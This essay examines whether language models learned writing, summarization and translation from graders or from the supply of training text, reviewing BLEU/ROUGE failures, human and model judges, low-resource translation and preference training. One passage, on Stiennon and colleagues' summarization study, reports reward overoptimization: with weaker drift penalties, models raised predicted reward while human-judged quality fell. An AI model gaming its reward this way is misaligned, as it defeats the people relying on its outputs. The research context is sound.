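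Reinforcement learning explains only part of the rise. GPT-4o already solved 60.3% of MATH problems, so about 55 of the 90 points gained since GPT-3 came before o1. The new training helped more on harder problems, such as those on the AIME.

When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1, they strongly preferred o1's for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o's for personal writing. The verifiability thesis predicts this pattern, which is nearly the reverse of what GPT-3 had shown four years earlier.

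Explaining the Riemann proof to people is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026) is writing a readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of several AI models. By 22 November, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

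## The graders that existed when the skills appeared

Researchers had been scoring translations and summaries automatically since the early 2000s, and they could always ask people to score text. The case against the verifiability thesis depends on nobody having been able to reliably score translations, summaries or prose when language models learned to produce them, so that assumption needs to be checked for each skill.

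### Counting shared words

BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, became the standard score for machine translation. It compares a machine's translation with a reference, a human translation of the same text. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates the fraction of the machine's sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four fractions, with a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference.

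*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar measures for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday because she was ill." The table scores two other sentences against it.

| Measure | "Illness led the minister to step down on Monday." | "The minister resigned on Monday because she was guilty." |
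|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Two-word sequences | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Three-word sequences | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Four-word sequences | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 0 | 86 |
| ROUGE-L (0 to 100) | 44 | 89 |

The first sentence means the same as the reference but gets a BLEU score of 0, while the second gets 86 despite giving a false and damaging reason for the resignation. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where at least some long sequences nearly always match, so a single sentence makes it look worse than it is. Over thousands of sentences, a system that makes fewer mistakes should share more words with the references. The method fails when one system simply words things differently.

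References can also be a poor model of good writing, since translators tend to stay close to the wording of the original. *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019) tested a model that corrects the output of translation systems. People judged the corrected translations better in every case, but BLEU fell on test sets whose references were translations of original writing. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag, Foster and colleagues reported that scores match human judgment better when people paraphrase the references first. The paraphrases tend to reward natural over literal wording.

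### Good summaries with low scores

The problem was clearest in summarization. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems' summaries of 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. One system was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The other two, BRIO and T0, had been trained on standard collections of articles and summaries. Three readers per article chose the best summary. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, compared with 36% and 30% for the runners-up.

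Automatic scores gave almost the opposite result. On older CNN articles that came with references, GPT-3 had a ROUGE-L of 24.7, compared with 31.4 for BRIO. On older BBC articles, GPT-3 had 20.6 and BRIO had 41.0. GPT-3's scores were lower than published results for copying an article's first three sentences. Goyal and colleagues also tried seven measures that need no reference, and none matched people's rankings on both sets of articles. Several gave GPT-3 low marks for factual accuracy, although the researchers rarely found a factual error when they read its summaries.

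The readers' ratings and the automatic scores had come from different articles, which might have explained why they conflicted. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (Jain, Keshava et al., 2023) removed that doubt by having three people rate summaries of 100 of the older CNN articles. GPT-3 averaged 4.80 out of 5, BRIO 4.65 and T0 4.27, but GPT-3 again had the lowest ROUGE-L score.

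The quality of the references explains part of the failure. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 18 model set-ups. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of systems in the same order. Tau is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they never agree. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.72 with relevance, which means the two agreed on about 86% of pairs. On BBC articles, its tau with faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to what the article says) was −0.27, which means they agreed on about 36% of pairs, fewer than the 50% expected by chance.

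Each BBC reference summary was the article's first sentence, which had been removed from the text that the models received. The reference could therefore contain facts that appeared nowhere in that text, and a system could match it better by making things up. On a scale from 0 to 1, readers gave these references an average of 0.37 for faithfulness and gave summaries by the instruction-tuned GPT-3 an average of 0.97.

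Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers to summarize some of the articles again. With these references, ROUGE-L tracked faithfulness much better. But each summary took a writer about 12 to 15 minutes and cost $4. So this kind of automatic grader works decently only after a skilled person has done the task for every test item.

GPT-2's ROUGE scores were barely above those of random sentences, but a much better model also scored badly, so the low scores don't prove that GPT-2's summaries were poor. Radford and colleagues found stronger evidence by reading the summaries, which muddled details.

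### Training a translator on its score

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) tested whether a model would translate better if its training rewarded a score like BLEU. The model first learned to imitate human translations, using 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. It then produced its own translations, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a similar score called GLEU, which pools all matching sequences of one to four words. GLEU has the same weakness as BLEU. It would give the good paraphrase about the minister 0.20 out of 1 and the false sentence 0.87.

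The extra training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16 for a combination of eight models. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 before the extra training and 4.44 after it. Human translations averaged 4.82, so there was still room to improve.

The paper offers three possible reasons: the sample may have been too small, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. Another result from the same test bears on the second reason. An older type of translation system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a human rating of 3.87. The first neural system scored 3.35 points higher on BLEU and 0.59 higher on the human rating. At that rate, the further 0.81 points of BLEU gained by training for the score should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell by 0.02.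 This rough comparison suggests that a BLEU point gained by training for the score raises human ratings less than one gained by building a better translator.

A reward closer to human judgment gave better results. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, as the reward. BLEU fell for some language pairs (from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese to English), but human raters found that the translations left out less of the original meaning. Their ratings of adequacy, a broader measure of how well a translation conveys that meaning, improved unevenly.

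Translation is therefore the weakest of the five examples of a skill without a grader. Years before GPT-3, researchers could use BLEU to distinguish a much better system from a worse one. But BLEU was too crude to improve a good translator much further, and GPT-3's pretraining did not use it.

### People as graders

No score like BLEU had caught on for fluent prose, style or advice, so researchers mostly relied on human judges. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran a test like the one Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3's news articles, but added stories and recipes. Each of 780 people read five short passages and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Those who read a mixture of human and GPT-2 passages were right 57.9% of the time, and those who read a mixture of human and GPT-3 passages were right 49.9% of the time, no better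 than guessing.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Clark and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was between 0.00 and 0.05 for the GPT-3 passages, yet people chose "definitely" about half the time. They cited the same features, such as formality or spelling mistakes, as evidence for opposite answers. One person wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up." Of the 150 explanations the researchers analysed, 45 were about spelling, grammar or punctuation, which GPT-3 usually got right.

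Brief training hardly helped graders tell machine text from human text. Clark and colleagues tried written instructions, practice passages with answers, and pairs of human and machine passages. The best result was 55% accuracy, and most of the improvement was on stories.

The recipes in this test come closest to plausible advice. A reader can tell whether a recipe sounds sensible, but has to cook it to find out whether it works. Readers had as much trouble telling GPT-3's recipes from human-written ones as they did with its news articles.

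People also disagreed when researchers asked them to judge the quality of writing rather than whether a machine wrote it. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, all three readers chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. When Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two summaries they preferred overall, agreement (alpha) was only 0.07. It rose to 0.32 when they asked which summary contained more facts, so people agreed somewhat more on a narrower question.

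Judges who disagree can still show which system is better if there are enough of them, and GPT-3's lead over the other two summarizers was statistically significant. Judges' choices can also train an automatic grader, as Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020 with a reward model for summaries. This model is an exception to the claim that no good automatic grader existed, but it appeared around the same time as GPT-3 and had no role in GPT-3's pretraining.

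### Language models as graders

Better automatic graders came from the language models themselves. Jain and colleagues showed a later version of GPT-3 four summaries with human scores, then asked it to score a new one. Its scores ranked GPT-3, BRIO and T0 in the same order as people did, overall and for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

This success was limited. The overall scores were very close, at 0.937, 0.929 and 0.904 out of 1, and one GPT-3 model was grading the work of another. In a separate test on individual summaries, the grader's scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.37 and 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. Still, the grader's history fits poorly with the verifiability thesis, because a model could grade summaries only after it had learned a great deal about language from text. The skill therefore helped to produce the grader.

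*LitBench* (2025) tested whether model judges could pick which of two stories from a Reddit writing forum people preferred. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse than much smaller reward models trained on some of the 43,000 pairs collected for the purpose. Small and open models without such training judged the stories poorly.

Graders do better when the requirements are explicit. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well graders could judge whether a text met detailed instructions. On the hardest of its three measures, human annotators scored 79.4. One widely available reward model scored 32.9, but a reward model built for the task scored 78.0, and a large general model acting as a judge scored 78.7. But following instructions is only part of writing well, and probably the easiest part to check.

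Model judges also agree with each other fairly well. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five of them rated 950 pieces of creative writing. Their agreement on quality had an alpha of 0.586, and pairs of judges rarely had opposite preferences.

But agreement among models can be misleading. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared model judges with experts on reviews of scientific literature. Two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those where they matched the experts poorly. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on a review's overall usefulness, so the quality of these reviews was not just a matter of taste. The paper suggests that the models shared a preference for polished text and gave too little weight to whether the cited literature supported the claims.

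That finding raises doubts about the common practice of validating graders by checking whether they agree with one another. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) used this method because, it explains, people with both the languages and the literary expertise to judge such work are scarce and expensive. Its four model judges agreed on 88.9% of rankings between systems, but they could all be making the same mistake.

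One way to guard against shared mistakes is to align the grading criteria with experts' views. Li, Jin and colleagues (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026) used such criteria in reinforcement learning meant to improve models' writing.

Some results are more favourable to model judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time about which of two research reports was better, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. But the test used ten pairs of reports, all written by AI. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two model judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, matched experts on a summary's coherence, consistency and relevance much better than paid online workers did. On fluency, the models and the workers tended to disagree with the experts.

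Automatic graders in 2026 are far better than word counts, and sometimes better than untrained people. They are most reliable at checking specific requirements and least reliable at judging whether writing is good. Some of these tests used small or older models, so the strongest current models may do better.

### Human selection in the training text

A defender of the thesis can reply that people had graded the text before any model learned from it. Radford and colleagues first experimented with Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, and found that many of its documents were unintelligible. Checking that much text by hand would have been too expensive. For GPT-2, they instead kept only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which used judgments people had already made for free. Much of the text had also been filtered earlier, by editors who rejected articles and authors who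 revised their drafts.

The choice of examples matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned GPT-3 five of the flawed BBC summaries as examples in its input, its faithfulness score dropped from 0.97 to 0.77. BRIO, which had been trained on such summaries, scored 0.58. People's efforts to keep bad writing out of the training text probably improved what models learned.

But this selection was a very coarse grader, since Reddit's votes amounted to one passing grade for a whole document, roughly 800 words long on average. The same rule applied to pages about mathematics and pages of prose, so it doesn't explain why models learned one before the other.

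The reply also changes the thesis. If it is enough that people once chose to share or publish good examples, the thesis becomes about the supply of examples rather than about checking results. That is much closer to what its critics say about pretraining.

### Recognizing before producing

Another reply is that models may learn to judge before they learn to produce, so that pretraining creates a grader inside the model. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this pattern with factual knowledge in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and wrote ten versions of each. They trained eight open models on these sentences and tested them throughout training. Some questions asked for the answer, and others asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The training text contained no questions of either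 type.

All the models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. At some points in training, they were well above chance at judging proposed answers but could produce almost no correct answers themselves. The training loss did not show this gap.

The most capable models showed a similar gap on real facts that few people write about. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it answered correctly about 50% of the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

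This fits a suggestion by Jain and colleagues. Their GPT-3 grader did fairly well with only one scored example, and they took this as a sign that it had learned the idea of judging a summary in pretraining. But the model had also been instruction-tuned, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

There are good reasons not to extend the finding to prose. Davidson and colleagues added their facts by fine-tuning existing models, not in pretraining. They treat what they call the aesthetic gap, such as recognizing Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to match it, as separate from the gap for facts, and they didn't test the aesthetic one. Recognizing a fact may also depend largely on familiarity. After the researchers trained the models on a changed version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A grader that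 works this way might approve any prose that sounds familiar, including clichés.

Even if pretraining teaches a model to tell good writing from bad, the training doesn't use that ability, because log loss never scores the model's own drafts. The ability could improve a model's writing only once developers began training models on graded outputs or having them choose among several drafts.

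## Translation across languages with much and little text

The effects of ease of checking and text supply are hard to separate by comparing skills as different as journalism and multiplication. Translation makes this easier because it is one skill that models learn in many languages. Checking a translation into French takes about as much work as checking one into Icelandic, since someone who knows the source and target languages has to compare it with the original, but far more text exists in French. Models should translate about equally well into every language if ease of checking decides how well they learn, and worse into languages with less text if the supply of text matters more.

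### GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote English better than other languages

GPT-2 is an extreme case because Radford and colleagues removed non-English pages from its training text. A language detector found about 10 MB of French in the remaining 40 GB, roughly 1/500 of what researchers usually gave systems that learned to translate without human translations. Besides the "parfum" quotation, the English pages contained stray bilingual sentences. One page translated "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" as "Patented without government warranty". Another translated "Did you go to the movies?" into ungrammatical French as "As-tu aller au cinéma?"

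With some example translations in its input, GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French on BLEU, a crude measure of translation quality. Both scores were low. The best system trained without human translations scored 33.5 into English, and GPT-2's score into French was slightly below that of an earlier method that only replaced each English word with a French one.

A bilingual sentence is equally useful for learning to translate in either direction, and the same bilingual reader can check both. The main difference between the two directions was how much training text GPT-2 had in the output language. Radford and colleagues attribute its higher score when translating into English to its strength in English.

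OpenAI didn't filter GPT-3's training text by language, and about 7% of the words were not English. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 example translations and compared its BLEU scores with the best results they had found for systems trained on human translations.

| Direction | GPT-3 | Trained translation system |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 32.6 | 45.6 |
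| German to English | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| English to German | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| Romanian to English | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 38.5 |

BLEU scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, because a language with many word endings gives a translator more chances to miss an exact match. But the trained system scored almost the same into Romanian as out of it, so word endings can't explain GPT-3's 18.5-point gap between the two directions.

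Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's tokens partly caused its poor Romanian. OpenAI had designed them for GPT-2's almost entirely English text, so they suit other languages less well. This would be a separate cause from a shortage of Romanian text, but it is also unrelated to how easy Romanian is to check.

### Accidental translations in PaLM's training text

Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM could also translate, although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for accidental translations in PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text. Their software labelled the language of each token, picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and searched those passages for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning.

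They found more than 30 million translation pairs. Only 0.34% of the documents or parts of documents they examined contained one, but these yielded thousands of pairs for even the rarest of the 44 languages and over a million for each of the most common. The pairs were good enough to train a separate French-to-English system, which scored 37.3 BLEU after learning from 3.3 million of them, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

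Languages with more text overall also had more translations, with a correlation of 0.94. To test whether the translations themselves mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. For the versions without translations, they replaced the passages that contained them, about 0.5% of the training examples, with other bilingual text to keep the total amount of text the same.

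The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English without any examples in the input. It groups languages by how much text PaLM's training data contained in each.

| Source languages | 1 billion parameters | Same, translations removed | 8 billion parameters | Same, translations removed | Full PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most text (French, German, Spanish, Italian) | 12.5 | 5.1 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 37.6 |
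| Medium (such as Russian, Chinese and Arabic) | 2.9 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 36.9 |
| Least text (such as Hindi, Greek and Lao) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 30.9 |

This test checks translations from every language in almost exactly the same way. The source texts were all translations of the same 1,012 English sentences, so BLEU compared every output with those originals. Yet the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 24.0 in the top group to 2.6 in the bottom group. Some of that drop probably reflects how different the languages are from English, since the four languages in the top group are all European and use the Latin alphabet.

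The removal experiment avoids that problem because it compares the same languages with and without the translations. Removing the translations, a tiny fraction of the training text, cut the smaller model's score for the top group by more than half. The larger model's score fell much less, so it must have learned most of what it needed from other text. When the researchers removed nearly all the non-English text, it still scored 17.3 when translating from the top group of languages. They suggest that it used foreign text their filters had missed and similarities between languages that share an alphabet.

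Writing in other languages declined more. With five examples in its input, the larger model's chrF score for translating from English into the top four languages fell from 47.7 to 25.8 when it had almost no non-English text. The chrF metric measures shared sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100.

The gap between the groups was much smaller for the full PaLM, which had far more parameters than the small models and was trained on about seven times as much text. A language that makes up a small share of a huge collection may still have enough text for a model to learn from.

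Low scores can also understate what a model has learned. When Briakou and colleagues prompted the full PaLM to translate out of English with the usual labels, such as "French:", about 31% of its sentences were in the wrong language. Using each language's own name for itself, such as "Français:", reduced that to 3% and raised the average chrF score from 31.1 to 45.0. The gains were largest for languages with less text, so part of the model's apparent weakness in those languages came from the prompts.

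### The best models against professional translators

The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people compare AI systems with professional translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, bilingual judges marked the errors in each translated passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organizers chose many of the texts because they expected machines to have difficulty translating them.

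Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best AI system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Professional translations, available for 15 of the pairs, ranked first or tied for first in only six.

Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages, because the judges and the systems differed. The table makes a safer comparison, between each model and the professionals who translated from English into the same language. Its last column gives the correlation between different judges' scores for the same translations.

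| Into | Professionals' score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +4.8 | 0.23 |
| Russian | 70.5 | +12.9 | +5.7 | +5.4 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | −3.4 | −5.5 | −9.9 | 0.28 |
| Czech | 84.5 | +4.2 | −3.7 | −4.9 | One judge |
| Estonian | 83.1 | −4.3 | −10.9 | −30.1 | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | −9.9 | −19.5 | −39.7 | 0.69 |
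| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | −17.9 | −1.5 | −22.8 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | +2.3 | −9.8 | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | +0.2 | Not judged | −1.9 | 0.17 |

All three models did better than the professionals in Chinese and Russian, and worse in Estonian and Icelandic. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers and Estonian little more than a million, so both have far less text. In Icelandic, Claude 4 was almost 40 points behind the professionals, while Gemini was about 10 behind. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

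The professional translations are an imperfect basis for comparison. Different agencies translated into different languages, and their work wasn't edited as carefully as a published book would be. The Russian translations were especially weak. Judges may also prefer a correct but plain translation to a livelier one, because their first task is to mark errors. To account for this, a translation researcher re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents and noted particularly natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. The professionals had slightly more of these passages, but Gemini still did better overall.

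The Bhojpuri results suggest that translation quality depends on more than the amount of text in a language. Bhojpuri has tens of millions of speakers in India and Nepal, but Kocmi and colleagues class it and Maasai as the two languages in the test with the fewest resources. Gemini still scored higher than the professionals in Bhojpuri, probably because the language is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so a model can apply much of what it has learned from Hindi text.

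A related language can also cause errors. Most written Arabic is Modern Standard Arabic, and several systems tended to write that when the task called for Egyptian Arabic. Gemini scored almost 18 points below the professionals, and some specialized translation systems scored below 4 out of 100. Text in similar languages is useful, but a model also needs enough examples of the right variety to learn how it differs.

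The Maasai scores don't show how models compare with people. Systems often wrote Swahili, which is from a different language family, instead of Maasai, and Kocmi and colleagues describe the translations as largely unusable. But the judges also gave the professional translations less than 10 points and hardly agreed with each other, so either those translations were very poor or the judging was unreliable.

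### Small languages are harder to check too

Languages with little text often have few people who can check translations, which weakens the whole comparison. For example, only four judges rated the Maasai translations, compared with 39 for Chinese. The usual automatic scores had not been shown to work for Maasai and Bhojpuri, so the organizers used a version of chrF instead.

The WMT (2026) conference added Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, and planned to test many language pairs without any human translation for comparison. The team behind *Pterodactyl* (2026), a system for grading translations, had no members who spoke Northern Sámi. They made a development set from 2,000 passages of existing translation data by adding random errors, such as missing words and wrong punctuation, to half of them. They acknowledge that the result is nowhere near equivalent to real data.

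An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* also reports that the languages researchers currently choose for multilingual tests tend to make models look better at small languages than they are.

Good graders do not explain why models did well in languages with plenty of text. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared graders' rankings with human scores from the 2025 evaluation, using eight translations of each of about 200 passages in Chinese and about 200 in Russian. The best standard automatic score agreed with people on which of two translations was better only about 53% of the time for Chinese and 54% for Russian, where guessing would give 50%.

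Language models that compared two translations at a time did better, but their rankings still matched people's only loosely. For Russian, the most successful judge picked the best of the eight translations 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Yet these are two of the languages in which all three models in the table outscored professionals.

Human judges also agreed less about the Chinese translations than about the Icelandic ones, which makes it hard to blame the models' poor Icelandic on a lack of reliable human judgment. The higher agreement doesn't prove that Icelandic is easier to check, because judges agree more easily when some translations are obviously bad, and the Icelandic systems' scores ranged from about 10 to 78, while the Chinese ones ranged from about 70 to 88.

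GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM provide clearer evidence than the models of 2025 because nobody graded their translations during pretraining. A shortage of graders therefore could not have held back their learning at that stage. The amount of available text and the similarity between languages explain their results much better than ease of checking does. By 2025, developers often trained translation systems on graded outputs as well, so a small language could suffer from a lack of both text and good graders.

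We also can't use this comparison to measure how much ease of checking matters in general, because translation is fairly difficult to check in every language. A skill that was equally common in the training text but much easier to check might still improve faster once developers began to train models on graded outputs.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, suggests that graders do matter at that stage. It describes five steps of training after pretraining. The first two, which imitated chosen examples, brought the model's score on an automatic quality measure to 76.2%. Training on pairs of better and worse translations raised it to 80.1%. The team then used reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. Some qualities improved, especially how fully the translations conveyed the original meaning,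 but the average slipped to 80.0% because a few languages with little text got worse. The team attributed this to the judge's weakness in those languages. A final round of training on better and worse translations, aimed at the problem languages and a few other weaknesses, raised the average to 81.8%.

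## How much each stage of training contributed

Researchers compare models whose training stopped at different stages to find out whether a skill came from pretraining, from imitating chosen examples, or from training on graded outputs.

### Summaries before and after preference training

Stiennon and colleagues compared three kinds of model, all built like GPT-3 but smaller. The pretrained models had a few good summaries as examples in their input. The supervised models had learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. The feedback models started as supervised models and then went through preference training.

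For the preference training, paid readers looked at a post and two summaries and chose the better one, almost 65,000 times in all. A reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each summary a score r, so that

P(a reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is 73%. With a two-point lead, it is 88%. The log loss again penalizes bad predictions, so the reward model learns from people's choices much as a language model learns from text they wrote.

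The supervised model then trained on summaries of its own, each of which earned the reward

R = r − β ln(p_new / p_supervised)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its summary, and p_supervised is the probability that the original supervised model gives to the same summary. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. With β at 0.05, as in the final models, a summary that has become 1,000 times more probable loses 0.35 points. The penalty encourages the model to keep trying different summaries and keeps them close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. In tests with weaker penalties, the predicted quality kept rising while readers' opinion of the summaries fell. Eventually, summaries with higher predicted quality tended to be worse.

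Readers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and readers tended to prefer longer ones. After a statistical correction for length, the preference for feedback models fell by about 5 percentage points, but readers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

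The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had casually added to their posts, while the reward model learned from thousands of hours of work by trained readers. Stiennon and colleagues write that a fair test would have required spending similar time collecting excellent summaries to imitate, which they couldn't afford. Their result shows that preference training can improve on casual demonstrations, but not that a model learns more from people's choices than from equally expensive demonstrations.

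The models also summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, although their summarization training had covered only Reddit posts. Readers scored the summaries from 1 to 7, giving the 6.7-billion-parameter pretrained model an average of 4.60, the supervised model 4.41 and the feedback model 5.25. The benefits of preference training carried over to news, but imitating Reddit summaries didn't help this model there. The feedback model's summaries were again longer, which probably accounts for 0.1 to 0.3 points of its lead over the pretrained model.

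Another experiment compared the reward model with ROUGE, the score based on shared words. The 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and either the reward model or ROUGE selected the best one. As the number of summaries grew, quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level, than with the reward model. This supports part of the verifiability thesis, since the better grader led to better summaries.

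In the experiment, readers found summaries picked from many of the supervised model's attempts about as good as those written by models with preference training, for the same average reward. This suggests that the supervised model could already write the better summaries, and that preference training mainly made it write them more often. The final 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model typically gave its own summaries a probability over a million times higher than the supervised model did, but over about 40 tokens that is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

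### Five examples instead of instruction tuning

Zhang and colleagues compared news summaries from GPT-3 base models with those from instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. The table gives readers' average coherence ratings, from 1 to 5, for summaries of 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The sizes of the instruction-tuned models are inferred from OpenAI's names for them.

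| Model | Parameters | No examples in the input | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 350 million | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Base | 6.7 billion | 1.77 | 3.87 |
| Base | 175 billion | 2.65 | 3.95 |
| Instruction-tuned | 350 million | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Instruction-tuned | 6.7 billion | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Instruction-tuned | 175 billion | 4.15 | 4.13 |

When summarizing without examples, the largest base model scored 2.65, while an instruction-tuned model with 1/500 as many parameters scored 4.02. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than size in this setting. But five examples raised the largest base model's score to 3.95, which closed 87% of the gap between it and the instruction-tuned model of the same size.

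The five short articles with summaries probably helped the base model by making clear what the task was. So few examples can hardly teach a model to summarize from scratch, and they don't change its parameters. They also came from a collection whose summaries readers rated 3.20 for coherence, well below the summaries the base model wrote after seeing five of them.

One of the base model's failures when prompted without examples fits this explanation. The model summarized an article about an expensive handbag in three readable sentences, one of them false, and then added, "What is the main idea of the article?" A school worksheet could plausibly continue that way.

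The examples closed somewhat less of the gap in relevance. They raised the largest base model's score from 3.50 to 4.34, compared with 4.60 for the instruction-tuned version. On BBC articles, examples raised the base model's coherence from 2.78 to 4.69, above the instruction-tuned model's 4.41. But the flawed BBC summaries used as examples lowered its faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.69, as they had lowered the instruction-tuned model's.

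### What InstructGPT learned from people

Instruction tuning usually starts with demonstrations, so it doesn't separate the effects of grading from those of imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The contractors then ranked model outputs for 33,000 requests to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning followed, with a penalty for drift like the one in the summarization study.

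The contractors liked plain GPT-3's answers least. A carefully chosen prompt with examples improved the answers, training on demonstrations improved them more, and preference training improved them further. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prompt 71% of the time. If we convert these percentages into score differences with the reward model's formula, the prompt closed about half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

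That is a smaller share than in the news summaries, probably in part because the requests were much more varied and a single prompt couldn't suit them all. InstructGPT had also learned the tastes of this group of contractors, but that matters less than it might seem, because a second group that had produced none of the training data preferred it about as often.

Later training also reduced how often models made things up, an error that log loss barely penalizes. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

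In another experiment relevant to the verifiability thesis, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models were only about as good as GPT-3 with the good prompt, and worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned to imitate the contractors' answers.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why the public collections taught the model less of what OpenAI's customers wanted than a far smaller set of demonstrations did. The collections were probably not varied enough, and they mostly contained tasks such as classification, which researchers had chosen partly because they are easy to score automatically. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

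### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a blog post about InstructGPT, described the later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The post argued that this training could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

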